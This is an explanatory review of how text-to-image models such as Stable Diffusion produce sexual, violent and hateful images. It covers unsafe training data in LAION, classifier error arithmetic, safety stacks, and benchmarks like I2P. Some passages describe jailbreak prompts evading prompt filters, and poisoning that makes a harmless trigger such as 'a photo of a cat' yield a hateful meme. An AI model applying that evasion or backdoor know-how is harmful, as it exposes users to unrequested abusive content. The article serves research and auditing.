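# How malicious prompts draw unsafe images out of text-to-image models, and the part played by training data

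## What passive exploitation is and how a prompt becomes an image

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Familiar examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Nano Banana. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, which include pornography, gore and racist cartoons. Researchers study Stable Diffusion more than any other model because anyone can download it. It was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned web images.

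Text-to-image models can also produce sexual, violent and hateful images, and some users set out to get them. The training data is plausibly to blame, but this is hard to prove because a model can draw things that no training image shows, and the programs researchers use to count unsafe images make many mistakes.

### Passive exploitation and proactive generation

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, use the phrase "passive exploitation" for finding prompts that produce unsafe images without changing the model. They say such prompts "unlock" unsafe behaviour that unsafe and biased training data has already embedded in the model. The final version (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the August proceedings of the USENIX Security conference.

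That sentence about unlocking makes two claims. The first is that the model can already make unsafe images, which must be true because the user changes only the prompt. The second is that the training data gave it this capacity. This is a causal claim and needs more evidence than the first, but Wu and colleagues cite earlier work for it and don't test it themselves.

The category covers both people who bluntly request an unsafe image and those who write a jailbreak prompt, meaning one designed to get such an image despite the safeguards.

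Wu and colleagues mainly study a different problem, which they call proactive generation. Someone tampers with the model before its public release (security researchers call this poisoning), so that a harmless prompt such as "a photo of a cat" produces a hateful meme. A company that builds its service on a model from a public platform may never notice the tampering, because the model behaves normally for nearly every other prompt. In passive exploitation, the user wants the unsafe image and harms other people by spreading it, whereas proactive generation exposes users to hateful memes they didn't ask for. Poisoning experiments are also of little use for understanding ordinary web data, because the attacker chooses both the harmful images and the words that trigger them.

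### From text to pixels

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it makes images by removing noise. It uses a text encoder, a starting grid of random noise, a network that removes the noise bit by bit, and a decoder.

The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the image. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, so it turns descriptions of similar scenes into similar numbers. Developers normally use a ready-made encoder and freeze it, so it keeps what it learned from its own training data. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0's image model was rigorously filtered for sexual material, while the data for its text encoder was not filtered for it at all.

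Next the program fills a small grid, called the latent, with random numbers. The latent is a compressed stand-in for the picture, and at this stage it is pure static. Different random numbers give a different image for the same prompt, which can change whether the image is safe. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran 256 test prompts through one of their models sixteen times each. No image was unsafe for 57% of the prompts, every image was unsafe for 2%, and the result depended on the random numbers for 40%. An unsafe output rate is therefore the probability of an unsafe image across both prompts and random draws.

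The program then denoises the latent. A neural network takes the noisy latent and the encoded prompt and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The program subtracts a little of that prediction and runs the network again on the result. Recovering a whole picture from noise in one step is too hard, so the program typically repeats this around 50 times, using the prompt each time. The composition emerges early, and details fill in later. Finally, the decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

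### The guidance formula

Left to itself, a network like this follows the prompt rather loosely. Nearly all diffusion systems fix that with a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

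Here z is the noisy latent at the current step, c is the encoded prompt, and ∅ is an empty prompt. The network's noise prediction is ε(z, c) with the prompt and ε(z, ∅) without it. Users typically set the guidance scale, s, between 0 and 20. The program uses the resulting prediction, ε̃. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z, ∅), where w is s minus one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one entry in the latent has the value 1.0, the network predicts noise of 0.2 there without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and s is 7. Then ε̃ = 0.2 + 7 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.9.

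The program estimates the clean picture from a noise prediction by computing (z − σε̃)/α, where α and σ give the proportions of picture and noise at that step. With α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the estimate is 1.1 without a prompt, 1.025 with the prompt but no guidance, and 0.575 with both. The prompt with guidance shifts the estimate by 0.525, seven times the 0.075 shift from the prompt alone. Guidance has no effect on parts of the picture where the predictions with and without the prompt are the same.

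*Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction to the field, shows that guidance amounts to a small step in the direction that makes the prompt a better description of the image. When s is above one, the step goes past the network's ordinary prediction for that prompt. Ho and Salimans caution that a learned network only approximates this, and they find that guidance makes images more typical of the prompt but less varied. The formula is the same whatever the content, so if the trained network strongly links a word to nudity, guidance strengthens the nudity just as it strengthens the stripes on a zebra.

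Newer systems rearrange these parts. Friedrich and colleagues trained one with a transformer as the denoising network and a language model as the text encoder. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger shift, from diffusion models to multimodal language models that handle text and images in one network. Some of these build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence, and have no separate text encoder. They follow complicated or slangy prompts far better, which helps all users, including those with bad intentions.

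### How captions tie words to pictures

The network learns its associations during training. The training program picks an image and its caption, adds a known amount of noise to the image, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, ‖ε(z, c) − ε‖², where ε(z, c) is the predicted noise and ε is the noise actually added. The program randomly drops some captions so that a single network learns to make both predictions in the guidance formula.

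The network learns what a word means only from the visual features that tend to appear with it in the training data. If images with "beach" in the caption tend to have a bright horizontal band, the word makes the noise easier to predict, and training strengthens the link between the two. Links between a word and exposed skin, or between a job title and one sex, form in the same way, because the error formula doesn't distinguish links the developers want from links they don't.

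The links also extend to similar concepts. When Wu and colleagues tampered with what a model drew for "cat", its pictures of dogs changed as well, and they attribute this to the similarity of the two concepts inside the model. This makes it hard to tell which training images contributed to a given output, since their captions needn't contain the word in the prompt.

Text-to-image models can also combine ideas they learned separately, which is most of what makes them useful. A network that has learned moss from some photographs and teapots from others can draw a mossy teapot, even if no such object appeared in its data. The encoded prompt contains both ideas, each of which influences the noise prediction, and repeated denoising produces a picture that combines them.

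A model can also assemble unsafe images of a kind that wasn't in its training data. Many hateful images consist of parts that are innocent on their own and insulting only when combined. Friedrich and colleagues cite this ability to combine parts as a possible explanation for why models still produce some unsafe images after training on data with every flagged image removed. So when a prompt "unlocks" an unsafe image, the model may be reproducing a kind of image from the data or assembling a new kind. Cleaning the data works directly only against reproduction.

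### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can intervene at almost every point in this process. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, call the full set of interventions a safety stack.

Before training, a developer can filter the data by running a classifier over the images and dropping the ones it flags. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on data filtered this way, using a detector from LAION, the organisation behind the index. Once a model exists, concept removal changes its internal weights so that it no longer depicts a chosen subject, which takes far less computation than retraining from scratch. A developer can also swap the text encoder for one like SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to weaken its representation of unsafe content.

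A prompt filter checks the text before any image exists. According to *InGuard* (2026), these filters often use small language models that are separate from the generator's own text encoder. A jailbreak prompt can therefore pass the filter and still steer the generator towards an unsafe image.

Other methods work inside the denoising loop. Safe Latent Diffusion, from the paper of the same name by Schramowski and colleagues, adds another noise prediction for a written list of unsafe subjects, then runs guidance in reverse to push the picture away from them. FlowGuard, described in *InGuard*, decodes half-finished images and stops the run if one looks unsafe. An image filter, such as the one that comes with Stable Diffusion, checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

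Some of these safeguards are much easier to remove than others. Anyone who downloads an open model can delete the filters around it, so Friedrich and colleagues consider measures taken during training more durable. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all nudity and violence from the training data, because their method uses what the model has learned about such material to steer away from it. But their own experiment suggests there is less reason to worry about this. In their nudity test, they got the best result by applying their method to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

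### What counts as unsafe

Studies use different definitions of an unsafe image. Schramowski and colleagues start from images that "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening" or otherwise cause anxiety. They narrow this to seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. When measuring sexual content, they count only exposed genitals.

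Friedrich and colleagues use nine categories, including animal cruelty, disasters, and weapons or drugs. The weapons category makes up 37.5% of the images they label unsafe in their original training set, and a policy like the one from Schramowski and colleagues might allow many of them. Friedrich and colleagues stress that their labels have nothing to do with the law. They could not legally train or test on child abuse material, so their numbers don't cover it.

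Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Bavalatti and colleagues found that the makers of prompt collections use terms such as "NSFW" and "sexual content" interchangeably, and had to relabel everything under a single scheme before making any comparisons.

People disagree about which images are unsafe even when they have a written policy to follow. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains about 10,000 images, some from the web and some AI-generated, labelled under eleven categories from OpenAI's DALL·E policy. The three annotators, all co-authors, reached a kappa of 0.47. On this measure of agreement, 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so 0.47 is moderate. The disagreement carries over to any classifier trained or tested on such labels.

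UnsafeBench's ranking of classifiers is out of date, but the pattern of their errors is still useful. Qu and colleagues scored the classifiers with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that drops both when a classifier misses unsafe images and when it flags safe ones. The best overall, OpenAI's GPT-4V, scored 0.709. Classifiers did well on sexual and shocking images, averaging close to 0.8, and badly on hateful images, where the best score was 0.533. Hateful images often depend on a symbol or an allusion. Wu and colleagues mention a classifier that was over 90% accurate across five kinds of unsafe image but only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes.

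Detectors trained on photographs also did worse on AI-generated pictures. The score of LAION's detector on sexual content fell from 0.783 to 0.678, partly because it missed nudity in the style of a painting. Such detectors are therefore less reliable for measuring the output of text-to-image models.

More recent evaluations find better tools but the same kinds of problems. Leng and colleagues had two annotators label 400 generated images, with a kappa of 0.786, and compared three classifiers against those labels. Stable Diffusion's own filter agreed with the humans on 59.0% of the images, an academic classifier on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) reports that older detectors do poorly on images unlike their training data. The accuracy of general-purpose multimodal models also varies widely between categories when the instructions define each category only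 broadly.

Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers over the same images, and their results show the disagreement most clearly. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier flagged. The generated images come from a model they trained after removing everything LlavaGuard had flagged.

| Classifier | 7.94 million AI-generated training images | 1.5 million web photographs | 10,000 images from the trained model |
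|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.2 | 0.9 | 16.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 19.3 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 2.4 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 9.2 |

LlamaGuard 3 flags ten times as many training images as LlavaGuard but little more than half as many outputs. The classifiers therefore differ in what they target, not only in how strict they are, so a contamination rate or an unsafe output rate means little without the name of the classifier used to measure it.

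### What classifier errors do to a percentage

The arithmetic is short. A classifier reports the unsafe images that it catches plus the safe ones that it flags by mistake:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

In UnsafeBench's hate category, the widely used classifier Q16 missed 30.6% of the unsafe images and raised false alarms on 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but raised false alarms on 42.5%. If a tenth of a model's images were hateful, Q16 would flag about 22% of all its images (0.10 × 0.694 + 0.90 × 0.166), and GPT-4V would flag about 47%. These false-alarm rates are probably high for everyday pictures, because Qu and colleagues found their images by searching for unsafe keywords and so collected many safe images that resemble unsafe ones. Even so, when unsafe images are rare, false alarms make up most of the images flagged.

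Schramowski and colleagues found that their classifiers still flagged 9% of images at the strongest setting. They estimate that the classifiers' false-alarm rate is also roughly 9%, so the true share of unsafe images could be close to zero.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages. If the true rates for two models are 10% and 40%, the rates measured with Q16, given the error rates above, would be 22% and 38%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 16, but the order stays the same. When Friedrich and colleagues checked for this with four classifiers, the measured rates differed by a factor of two, but their main models ranked in the same order under all four.

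That reassurance depends on the classifier making the same errors on every model, and on every model drawing what the prompt describes. Leng and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 50 convoluted prompts from posts on the message board 4chan, and 80.0% of the resulting images were garbage: black patches, scrambled lettering or meaningless shapes. The figure was 75.5% for harmless rewrites of the same prompts, so the unsafe words weren't the reason. The classifier correctly labelled 99.4% of the garbled images from the unsafe prompts as safe. For prompts of this kind, a low rate of unsafe output mostly means that the model couldn't follow the prompt.

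## Audits of the training data

If training data is the source of unsafe images, it must contain such images, or at least the parts a model would need to assemble them. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models. Stable Diffusion is an exception because its developers drew on an index that LAION published. Most public audits of image training data therefore concern LAION's datasets, mainly LAION-400M from 2021 and the much larger LAION-5B from 2022.

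### How LAION collected its images

LAION started from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the program that searched the archived pages for images with alt text, the short description that screen readers use for blind visitors. The program downloaded each image and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

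Next, CLIP turned each image and its text into two lists of numbers, and the program computed their cosine similarity, which is higher when the image and text match better. The program dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English captions.

This filter only tests whether the caption matches the image, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption passes.

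Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal images, but they labeled other offensive ones and left them in so that researchers could study them and users could decide what to drop. Their detector tagged 3% of the images as NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning sexual or otherwise unsuitable). Stable Diffusion was already public when they recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation.

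LAION distributes captions and links to images, so anyone who trains on the data has to download the images. The dataset gets harder to audit every year as links stop working. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a copy that recovered 90.7% of LAION-400M in September 2022. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, tried 1,004,277 links from a re-released LAION-5B and got 464,161 images, or 46%. An auditor today sees less than half of the images a model may have trained on, and the missing images may differ from those still available.

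### Searching the captions

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited LAION-400M within weeks of its release. They began with a search page that used CLIP to find the images closest to a query. Ordinary words for women, relatives and nationalities brought up pornography, including depictions of rape.

CLIP has biases of its own, so the results might reflect the search engine more than the dataset. Birhane and colleagues therefore downloaded all 413,871,335 captions and searched the text directly. For each of three words that had repeatedly returned pornography, they counted the captions containing it and checked how many had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or the web address. The last column below gives the share of those listed-term matches that LAION's own tag marked as NSFW.

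| Word in the caption | Captions found | With a listed sexual term | Of those, tagged NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |

LAION had announced that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW. Even if that were right, the share could be much higher for individual words. A model learns a word from the images paired with it, so if a third of those images are NSFW, they can strongly affect what the model learns for that word while barely changing the overall percentage.

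The percentages in the table are rough. The list of sexual terms includes "adult" and "hot", which appear in many innocent captions, and a search that ignores word boundaries would also find "hot" inside "photo". LAION's tag was based only on the image, so the low figures in the last column probably mean both that the tag missed some pornography and that the word list caught harmless pictures. Birhane and colleagues also picked words that had already given bad results, so the table's percentages can't be applied to the whole dataset.

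### Counting hateful captions

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, took proper samples. They wanted to test a popular belief among developers that a big enough dataset drowns out its bad entries. They drew 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. A text classifier called pysentimiento scored each caption from 0 to 1 on whether it was hateful, aimed at a specific group, or aggressive. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is a simple percentage:

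Hate Content Rate = 100 × captions scoring above the threshold ÷ captions sampled

With a threshold of 0.5 on any of the three scores, the rate was 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The central estimates differ by 15%, but Birhane and colleagues report an increase of nearly 12%, a cautious figure that compares the top of the first estimate's confidence interval with the bottom of the second's. LAION-2B-en is also more than five times as large, so the estimated number of captions over the threshold rises from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

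These results don't support the belief that scale fixes the problem, though it is less clear whether scale causes it. Birhane and colleagues note that LAION also relaxed its CLIP cut-off between the two datasets, from 0.3 to 0.28, and they suspect that the larger dataset drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the web. Two datasets aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The level is also less certain than the narrow confidence intervals imply, because they account for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, pysentimiento gave a hate score of 0.902 to a partisan headline about government spending on illegal immigrants. If the classifier flagged one in 400 harmless captions, those mistakes would make up 0.25 of the 0.344 percentage points.

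Birhane and colleagues compared captions with images and found that LAION's NSFW score for an image correlated only weakly (0.227) with the hate score of its caption. After they dropped every image at or above LAION's recommended NSFW cut-off, 0.24% of the remaining captions still scored as likely hateful. Some extremely abusive captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, came with inoffensive pictures. An image filter won't remove such pairs, and a model trained on them can link abusive words to ordinary pictures.

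*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) also tests models trained on the two datasets. The models labelled photographs of people, especially Black men, in racist and dehumanising ways, and training on the larger dataset made this worse. But the models were matching pictures with text, not generating pictures, so the results are only indirect evidence about image generators.

### Matching images against known abuse material

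Word searches and random samples work poorly for finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because it is rare and because looking for it is a crime in the United States, even for research. Investigators therefore use hashes, short digital fingerprints computed from image files. They compare a dataset's hashes with lists of known abuse images kept by child-protection organisations, without anyone having to look at the pictures. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, since changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash can still match an image after small edits such as resizing.

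Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, applied both kinds, along with other automated methods, to LAION-5B. Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology, mainly used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers viewed no abuse content and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally inspect such images, confirmed matches where possible.

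The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries. The team found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

Thiel called this "a significant undercount" because the lists of known images are incomplete, many links had died, he had no access to the images LAION originally downloaded, and classifiers that label images as unsafe make errors. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links he checked were dead. If dead links led to abuse images as often as live ones, that alone would raise the count by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), and he expects the share among dead links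 to be higher because hosts take such images down. His "gut feeling" was that the real total could be two to five times what he found.

The count of 1,008 can't be turned into a reliable percentage of the dataset. LAION later gave 0.000017%, which is too low because it divides by all 5.8 billion entries when Thiel had examined only 32 million. Dividing by 32 million would give too high a figure, since he chose the entries most likely to be abusive.

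### LAION's response and the cleaned re-release

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION (2023) stressed that it distributed only links, that it had filtered for illegal content before release, and that it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that gets abuse images taken offline. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION had made a real attempt to filter the data but had done it poorly. It had relied on its own keywords and machine-learning filter, when a child-safety organisation could have helped it screen out all known material during collection. LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

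Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION compared its stored hashes of every image in the original with 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre, plus a list from Thiel, and removed the 2,236 links that matched. It also removed links to children's private information that Human Rights Watch had reported, and tens of millions of other suspicious entries. About 5.5 billion entries remained. A stricter edition also leaves out most sexual images, bringing the total removed to 176 million, or 3% of the original.

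LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to material known to its partners, and says this refutes claims of "many thousands". The bound is fair as far as dead links go, since many of the 2,236 probably lead nowhere now. But LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized copies of known images, and no list contains abuse that nobody has reported. The two specialist organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches between them, so at least 1,089 of the links came from Thiel's list alone. Some of those may be false matches, as experts had validated only 1,008 of his finds. Still, the organisations' 16.2 million hashes missed nearly half the suspected links, so matching against them is a poor basis for ruling out a larger total.

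Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion's development, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, and that a partner company, Runway, had released the criticised version 1.5. The Register noted that Stability AI did not say whether the subset contained abuse images. Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that had no added safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway had removed its copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the time the dataset was re-released. The removal came late, since Thiel had estimated that thousands of models were probably built on version 1.5.

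### Newer audits and closed datasets

Datasets used to train safety filters can also contain abusive images. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* described an audit of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. Hash matching and manual review found nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. The centre had not looked for material it didn't already know. It found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. The website had hosted the collection since 2019 and removed the identified images after the centre notified it.

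New open datasets get more cleaning. *MONET* (2026) used Re-LAION's stricter list to drop 1.29 million images, then removed another 1.19 million flagged by at least one of several NSFW classifiers, leaving 118.6 million. A final manual check of the 100 nearest neighbours of a few unsafe images found no others. That is encouraging, but the check was tiny for a dataset of this size, and the paper doesn't guarantee that the filters caught everything.

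Commercial developers publish far less about their training data. Google's first Imagen model was trained partly on LAION-400M, which its developers audited and found to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google never released that model and told 404 Media that later versions used no LAION data. Birhane and colleagues complained in 2023 that the papers on Imagen and Parti, another Google model, left out critical details about training data, and that little was known about the data behind DALL·E. In 2026, Friedrich and colleagues still listed proprietary datasets as one of two main obstacles to tracing unsafe outputs to training data.

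In the biggest recent disclosure, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected child-abuse images from its AI training data in 2025, according to a Bloomberg article republished in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports that year, mostly from Amazon, up from 67,000 in 2024. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that Amazon's reports concerned existing images of real victims. Earlier coverage had left open whether the images were AI-generated.

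These numbers are hard to interpret. Amazon said it deliberately set its matching threshold so low that a high percentage of the reports were false positives. It also said it removed the images before training and had no information about their origin that would help investigators. Its figures cover AI training in general, so they don't show how many images, if any, were meant for a text-to-image model.

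Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported possible abuse material. Meta and Anthropic said they scan too, and Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how much legal pornography, gore or hate propaganda went into a model. Thiel suspects that closed datasets have the same problem to varying degrees, and he pointed out that he could examine LAION-5B only because it was open. The most transparent developer therefore received the most criticism, because critics could not examine its competitors' data.

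### What the data can predict about a model

An audit can show what a model could have learned, but not what it did learn. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, so an image in the full index may not have been used in training. Even if it was, its presence doesn't prove that it changed the model's output. Thiel's report says that abuse images in the data likely influence the model, but not necessarily much beyond its existing ability to combine what it learned separately about children and about sex. If their added influence is small, deleting every known abuse image would leave much of the danger in place.

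Girrbach and colleagues compared the contents of the data with the behaviour of models, though for gender bias rather than unsafe images. They used automatic tools to label nearly 200 million pictures of people in LAION-400M. About 42% showed men and 35% women, and the rest were mixed or unclear. They then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching images with those in the whole dataset. Middle Eastern people's share was about three times as large in the matching images (an increase of 206%), Black people's share was 51% higher, and White people's share was 22% lower.

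Such labels also contain errors. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran two face-analysis programs over 79,902 faces from the re-released LAION-5B. One classed 57% to 61% of them as male and the other more than 70%. That gap is much larger than the half-point margin of error they calculated for their sampling, but both programs classed more faces as male than female, and both sets of results linked men with angry expressions and women with happy ones.

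Girrbach and colleagues tested whether models pick up such patterns, using thousands of words for social roles and occupations. For each word, they measured how often images captioned with it in LAION-400M showed women rather than men. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generate 100 pictures for each word and measured the same thing. In a linear fit, the imbalance in the data accounted for about 64% of the variation between words in the models' output (R² ≈ 0.64).

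That is a strong relationship for such a crude measure, and it is consistent with models learning their associations from captions. It doesn't mean that training data caused 64% of the bias. These versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million undisclosed image–text pairs, also largely from the web. If those pairs had the same imbalances, part of the match with LAION could come from the encoder. Girrbach and colleagues also tried to examine race, but too few of their words appeared with non-white people for a clear result.

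## Tests with prompts written by real users

An audit starts from the training data. Researchers can also start from the output, by giving a model prompts that people have actually written and counting the unsafe images that come back. Two groups did this with prompts they gathered within months of Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022. Schramowski and colleagues built I2P, a test set that researchers still use. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsafe Diffusion*, compared four models on four sets of prompts. (Much of the same team later made UnsafeBench.)

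Both groups found many unsafe images and blamed the training data. Their counts are believable within limits, but their evidence that the training data was the cause is much weaker.

### Collecting I2P

Schramowski and colleagues first tried a test from research on language models, but its offensive text didn't describe anything to draw, and Stable Diffusion mostly turned it into pictures of jumbled letters. They needed text written for an image generator, so they went to Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion images alongside the prompts users typed on the model's official Discord server.

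I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", is a set of 4,703 prompts. In September and October 2022, the researchers searched Lexica for 26 words and phrases, such as "vandalism" and "eating disorder", that described their seven categories of inappropriate image. They kept the prompts behind the top 250 images for each search, then removed duplicates.

Lexica's search uses CLIP to compare the search term with the stored images, not with their prompts. A prompt therefore got into I2P because Stable Diffusion had already made an image from it that matched a search term such as "violence". This is how I2P can include prompts that contain no unsafe words but lead to unsafe images. Since every prompt came from a search for unsafe images, I2P can't be used to measure how often ordinary users see them. It is also probably a harder test for Stable Diffusion than for a model that interprets the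 same words differently.

### What Stable Diffusion drew

Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards to generate ten images for each prompt, 47,030 in all. They checked the images with two classifiers. The first, Q16, was trained on pictures that people in the United States had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral), and it flags an image if it predicts an average rating below 2.5. Those pictures included almost no nudity, so the researchers added NudeNet, a nudity detector. They counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

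The classifiers flagged 39% of the images. The rate was lowest for harassment and illegal activity, at 34% each, and highest for shocking content, at 52%. For sexual prompts, it was 35%.

Schramowski and colleagues also report that someone who picks 25 of the prompts at random and makes ten images from each should expect about 96% of the images from the worst prompt to be inappropriate. Because this figure describes only the worst prompt in a batch, it grows with the size of the batch, and so does the effect of classifier errors. Schramowski and colleagues question whether the measure suits larger batches.

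### Why blocking bad words catches so little

The researchers ran the prompts through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. Only 1.5% of the prompts, about 70, counted as toxic. Even if every image from those 70 was unsafe, they would account for only 1.5 of the 39 percentage points. At least 96% of the flagged images therefore came from prompts that a toxicity filter would have let through.

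This happens because a toxicity score depends on rude and abusive wording, while the generator draws whatever scene the words describe.

Toxic prompts also don't always produce unsafe images. Qu and colleagues tested 500 4chan posts, all rated toxic by Perspective, and 404 Lexica prompts, of which 1% were toxic. The Lexica prompts produced unsafe images 27.72% of the time, compared with 15.83% for the 4chan posts, which can be insulting without describing a picture.

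A prompt with a low toxicity score isn't necessarily innocent, because people can describe nudity or a wound without being rude. A list of sexual and violent words would catch more of these prompts than Perspective did. When Qu and colleagues dropped every prompt that contained one of 66 unsafe keywords, the unsafe output rate fell by only about a third, from 14.56% to 9.34%. Even this result favoured the word list, because they had used the same keywords to find their Lexica prompts.

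### How much of the 39% to believe

The classifiers also flagged harmless pictures, so 39% is probably too high. The false-alarm rate of about 9% that Schramowski and colleagues estimated comes from pictures that Safe Latent Diffusion had steered away from unsafe subjects. Rearranging the earlier formula for classifier errors gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

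With a false-alarm rate of 9% and no misses, the true rate is (0.39 − 0.09) ÷ 0.91, or 33%.

The false-alarm rate for the unaltered model was probably higher than 9%, because strong steering tends to make pictures more cheerful, and a classifier is more likely to mistake a harmless picture for an unsafe one if it is gloomy. There was already a sign of false alarms in the abandoned test with offensive text, where the classifiers flagged 40% of the images although many showed only letters.

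Qu and colleagues provide a second estimate of Q16's errors, from a test on generated images they had labelled by hand. Q16 caught 73% of the unsafe images, but only 49% of the images it flagged were unsafe. Together with its overall accuracy of 70%, this implies that it wrongly flagged about 30% of the safe images. With these error rates, the formula gives a true rate for I2P of about 21%. This estimate is rough, because the two groups used different categories and Schramowski and colleagues also used NudeNet. Still, a range of a fifth to a third is a more sensible estimate than 39%, and it is high for prompts with so little toxic language.

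### Five categories and 800 labelled images

Qu and colleagues based their definition of "unsafe" on the images. They collected 4,047 prompts from 4chan and Lexica, generated three images from each with Stable Diffusion, and kept the 4,840 images that Q16 flagged. A clustering program sorted these into 16 groups of similar pictures. Two of the researchers described the ten most typical pictures in each group and looked for common themes. They found five unsafe themes: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. A sixth theme covered safe pictures that Q16 had wrongly flagged.

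The political category is much broader than the others. One Lexica prompt that Qu and colleagues give as an example describes Donald Trump smiling and holding some green gems. A company may have good reasons to keep such pictures off its service, but few people would group them with gore. The five categories also leave out self-harm, which I2P covers.

Existing classifiers either labelled images only as safe or unsafe or covered one kind of content, so the researchers built their own classifier. Three of them labelled 800 generated images, 200 from each of the four prompt sets, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.49). They judged 580 images safe. They trained the classifier on 60% of the images and tested it on the rest. It passes CLIP's numerical description of an image to five small neural networks, one for each category, which each produce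 a yes-or-no output.

The classifier was 90% accurate on the test images, compared with 75% for Stable Diffusion's built-in filter and 70% for Q16. It caught 78% of the unsafe images, and 87% of the images it flagged were unsafe. The safe images it flagged partly offset the unsafe ones it missed, so on similar images the measured rate of unsafe images should be about nine tenths of the true rate (0.78 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.90).

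The classifier is less reliable for individual categories. Only 35 of the 800 images were hateful, which left about 21 for training and 14 for testing. This small sample may partly explain the poor results on hateful memes that Wu and colleagues pointed out.

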